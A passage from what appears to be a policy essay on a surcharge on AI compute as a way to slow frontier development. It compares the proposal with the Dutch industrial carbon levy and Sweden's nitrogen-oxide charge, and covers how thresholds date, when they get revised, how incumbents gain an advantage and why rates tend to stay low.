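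The Dutch carbon levy on industry resembles the surcharge, because companies pay only for emissions above their free allowances. NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026) reports that about 250 companies emitted 41.1 million tonnes in 2025 and received allowances for 39.4 million, or 96 per cent. They will pay an estimated €37 million to €97 million, the first net revenue the levy has raised. An inspectorate that depended on the levy would have waited years for any money. The earlier lack of revenue could mean that companies cut their emissions or that the allowances were generous, so it does not show how well the levy worked.

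### Thresholds that date and rates that stay low

A fixed threshold can become too low for some companies and too high for others. A company that uses a tenth of the threshold amount will reach it in about 28 months if its compute grows 2.7-fold a year, as newly installed computing power did from 2024 to 2025. The surcharge could therefore soon apply to companies that nobody meant to slow down. Meanwhile, better methods would let other developers build dangerous models without reaching the threshold. Raising it would spare the ordinary companies but leave more of the dangerous work untaxed.

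Officials could revise the threshold every year, as Sanders's wealth fund bill would do for its compute threshold. felipecalerof suggests setting a path in advance that officials could override, or adopting automatic rules that tighten the limits when certain warning signs appear. Quick revisions would also make the choice between a levy and a limit less important, since Weitzman's result assumes that the government can't correct its mistake for a while.

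A surcharge on the largest developers may still favour them over new rivals. An incumbent may have done its most expensive research before the surcharge began, so it has the results without having paid the surcharge. If it now needs $15 billion of R&D compute a year to stay ahead, it pays $5 billion under the schedule above. A challenger that needs $30 billion of compute to catch up within a year pays $20 billion. It could avoid the surcharge by spreading the work over three years, but by then the leader would have advanced further. Smaller companies might also struggle to afford the staff and tests for a good safety case.

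Larger plants had an advantage in Sweden too. In 2007, plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year emitted 194 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per gigawatt-hour, while the smaller plants in the scheme emitted 330. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think this was partly because the most effective equipment is expensive and a plant cannot buy a fraction of it. A refund based on output therefore tends to move money from small plants to large ones.

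Some supporters of a slowdown might accept a weak levy now and hope to strengthen it later. Starting weak would give officials practice and make the levy easier to pass, which felipecalerof counts in its favour. But governments often leave such rates unchanged. Sweden raised its charge on nitrogen oxides only once between 1992 and 2024. Emissions per unit of energy have hardly fallen since the mid-2010s, and the Swedish EPA concluded in its report on 2021 that the charge no longer gave many companies enough reason to cut further. The Dutch government plans to scrap its carbon levy because of concerns about competitiveness.

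Britain's frozen fuel duty suggests that writing future increases into the law may not help either. Sweden had more success by starting with a high rate and using the refund to reduce opposition. It then extended the charge from about 200 plants to about 400 within five years, as monitoring became cheaper. Starting with a high rate for AI would require more confidence that a slowdown was needed. felipecalerof also notes the opposite worry, that a government with the power to slow AI might use it even when another policy would work better.
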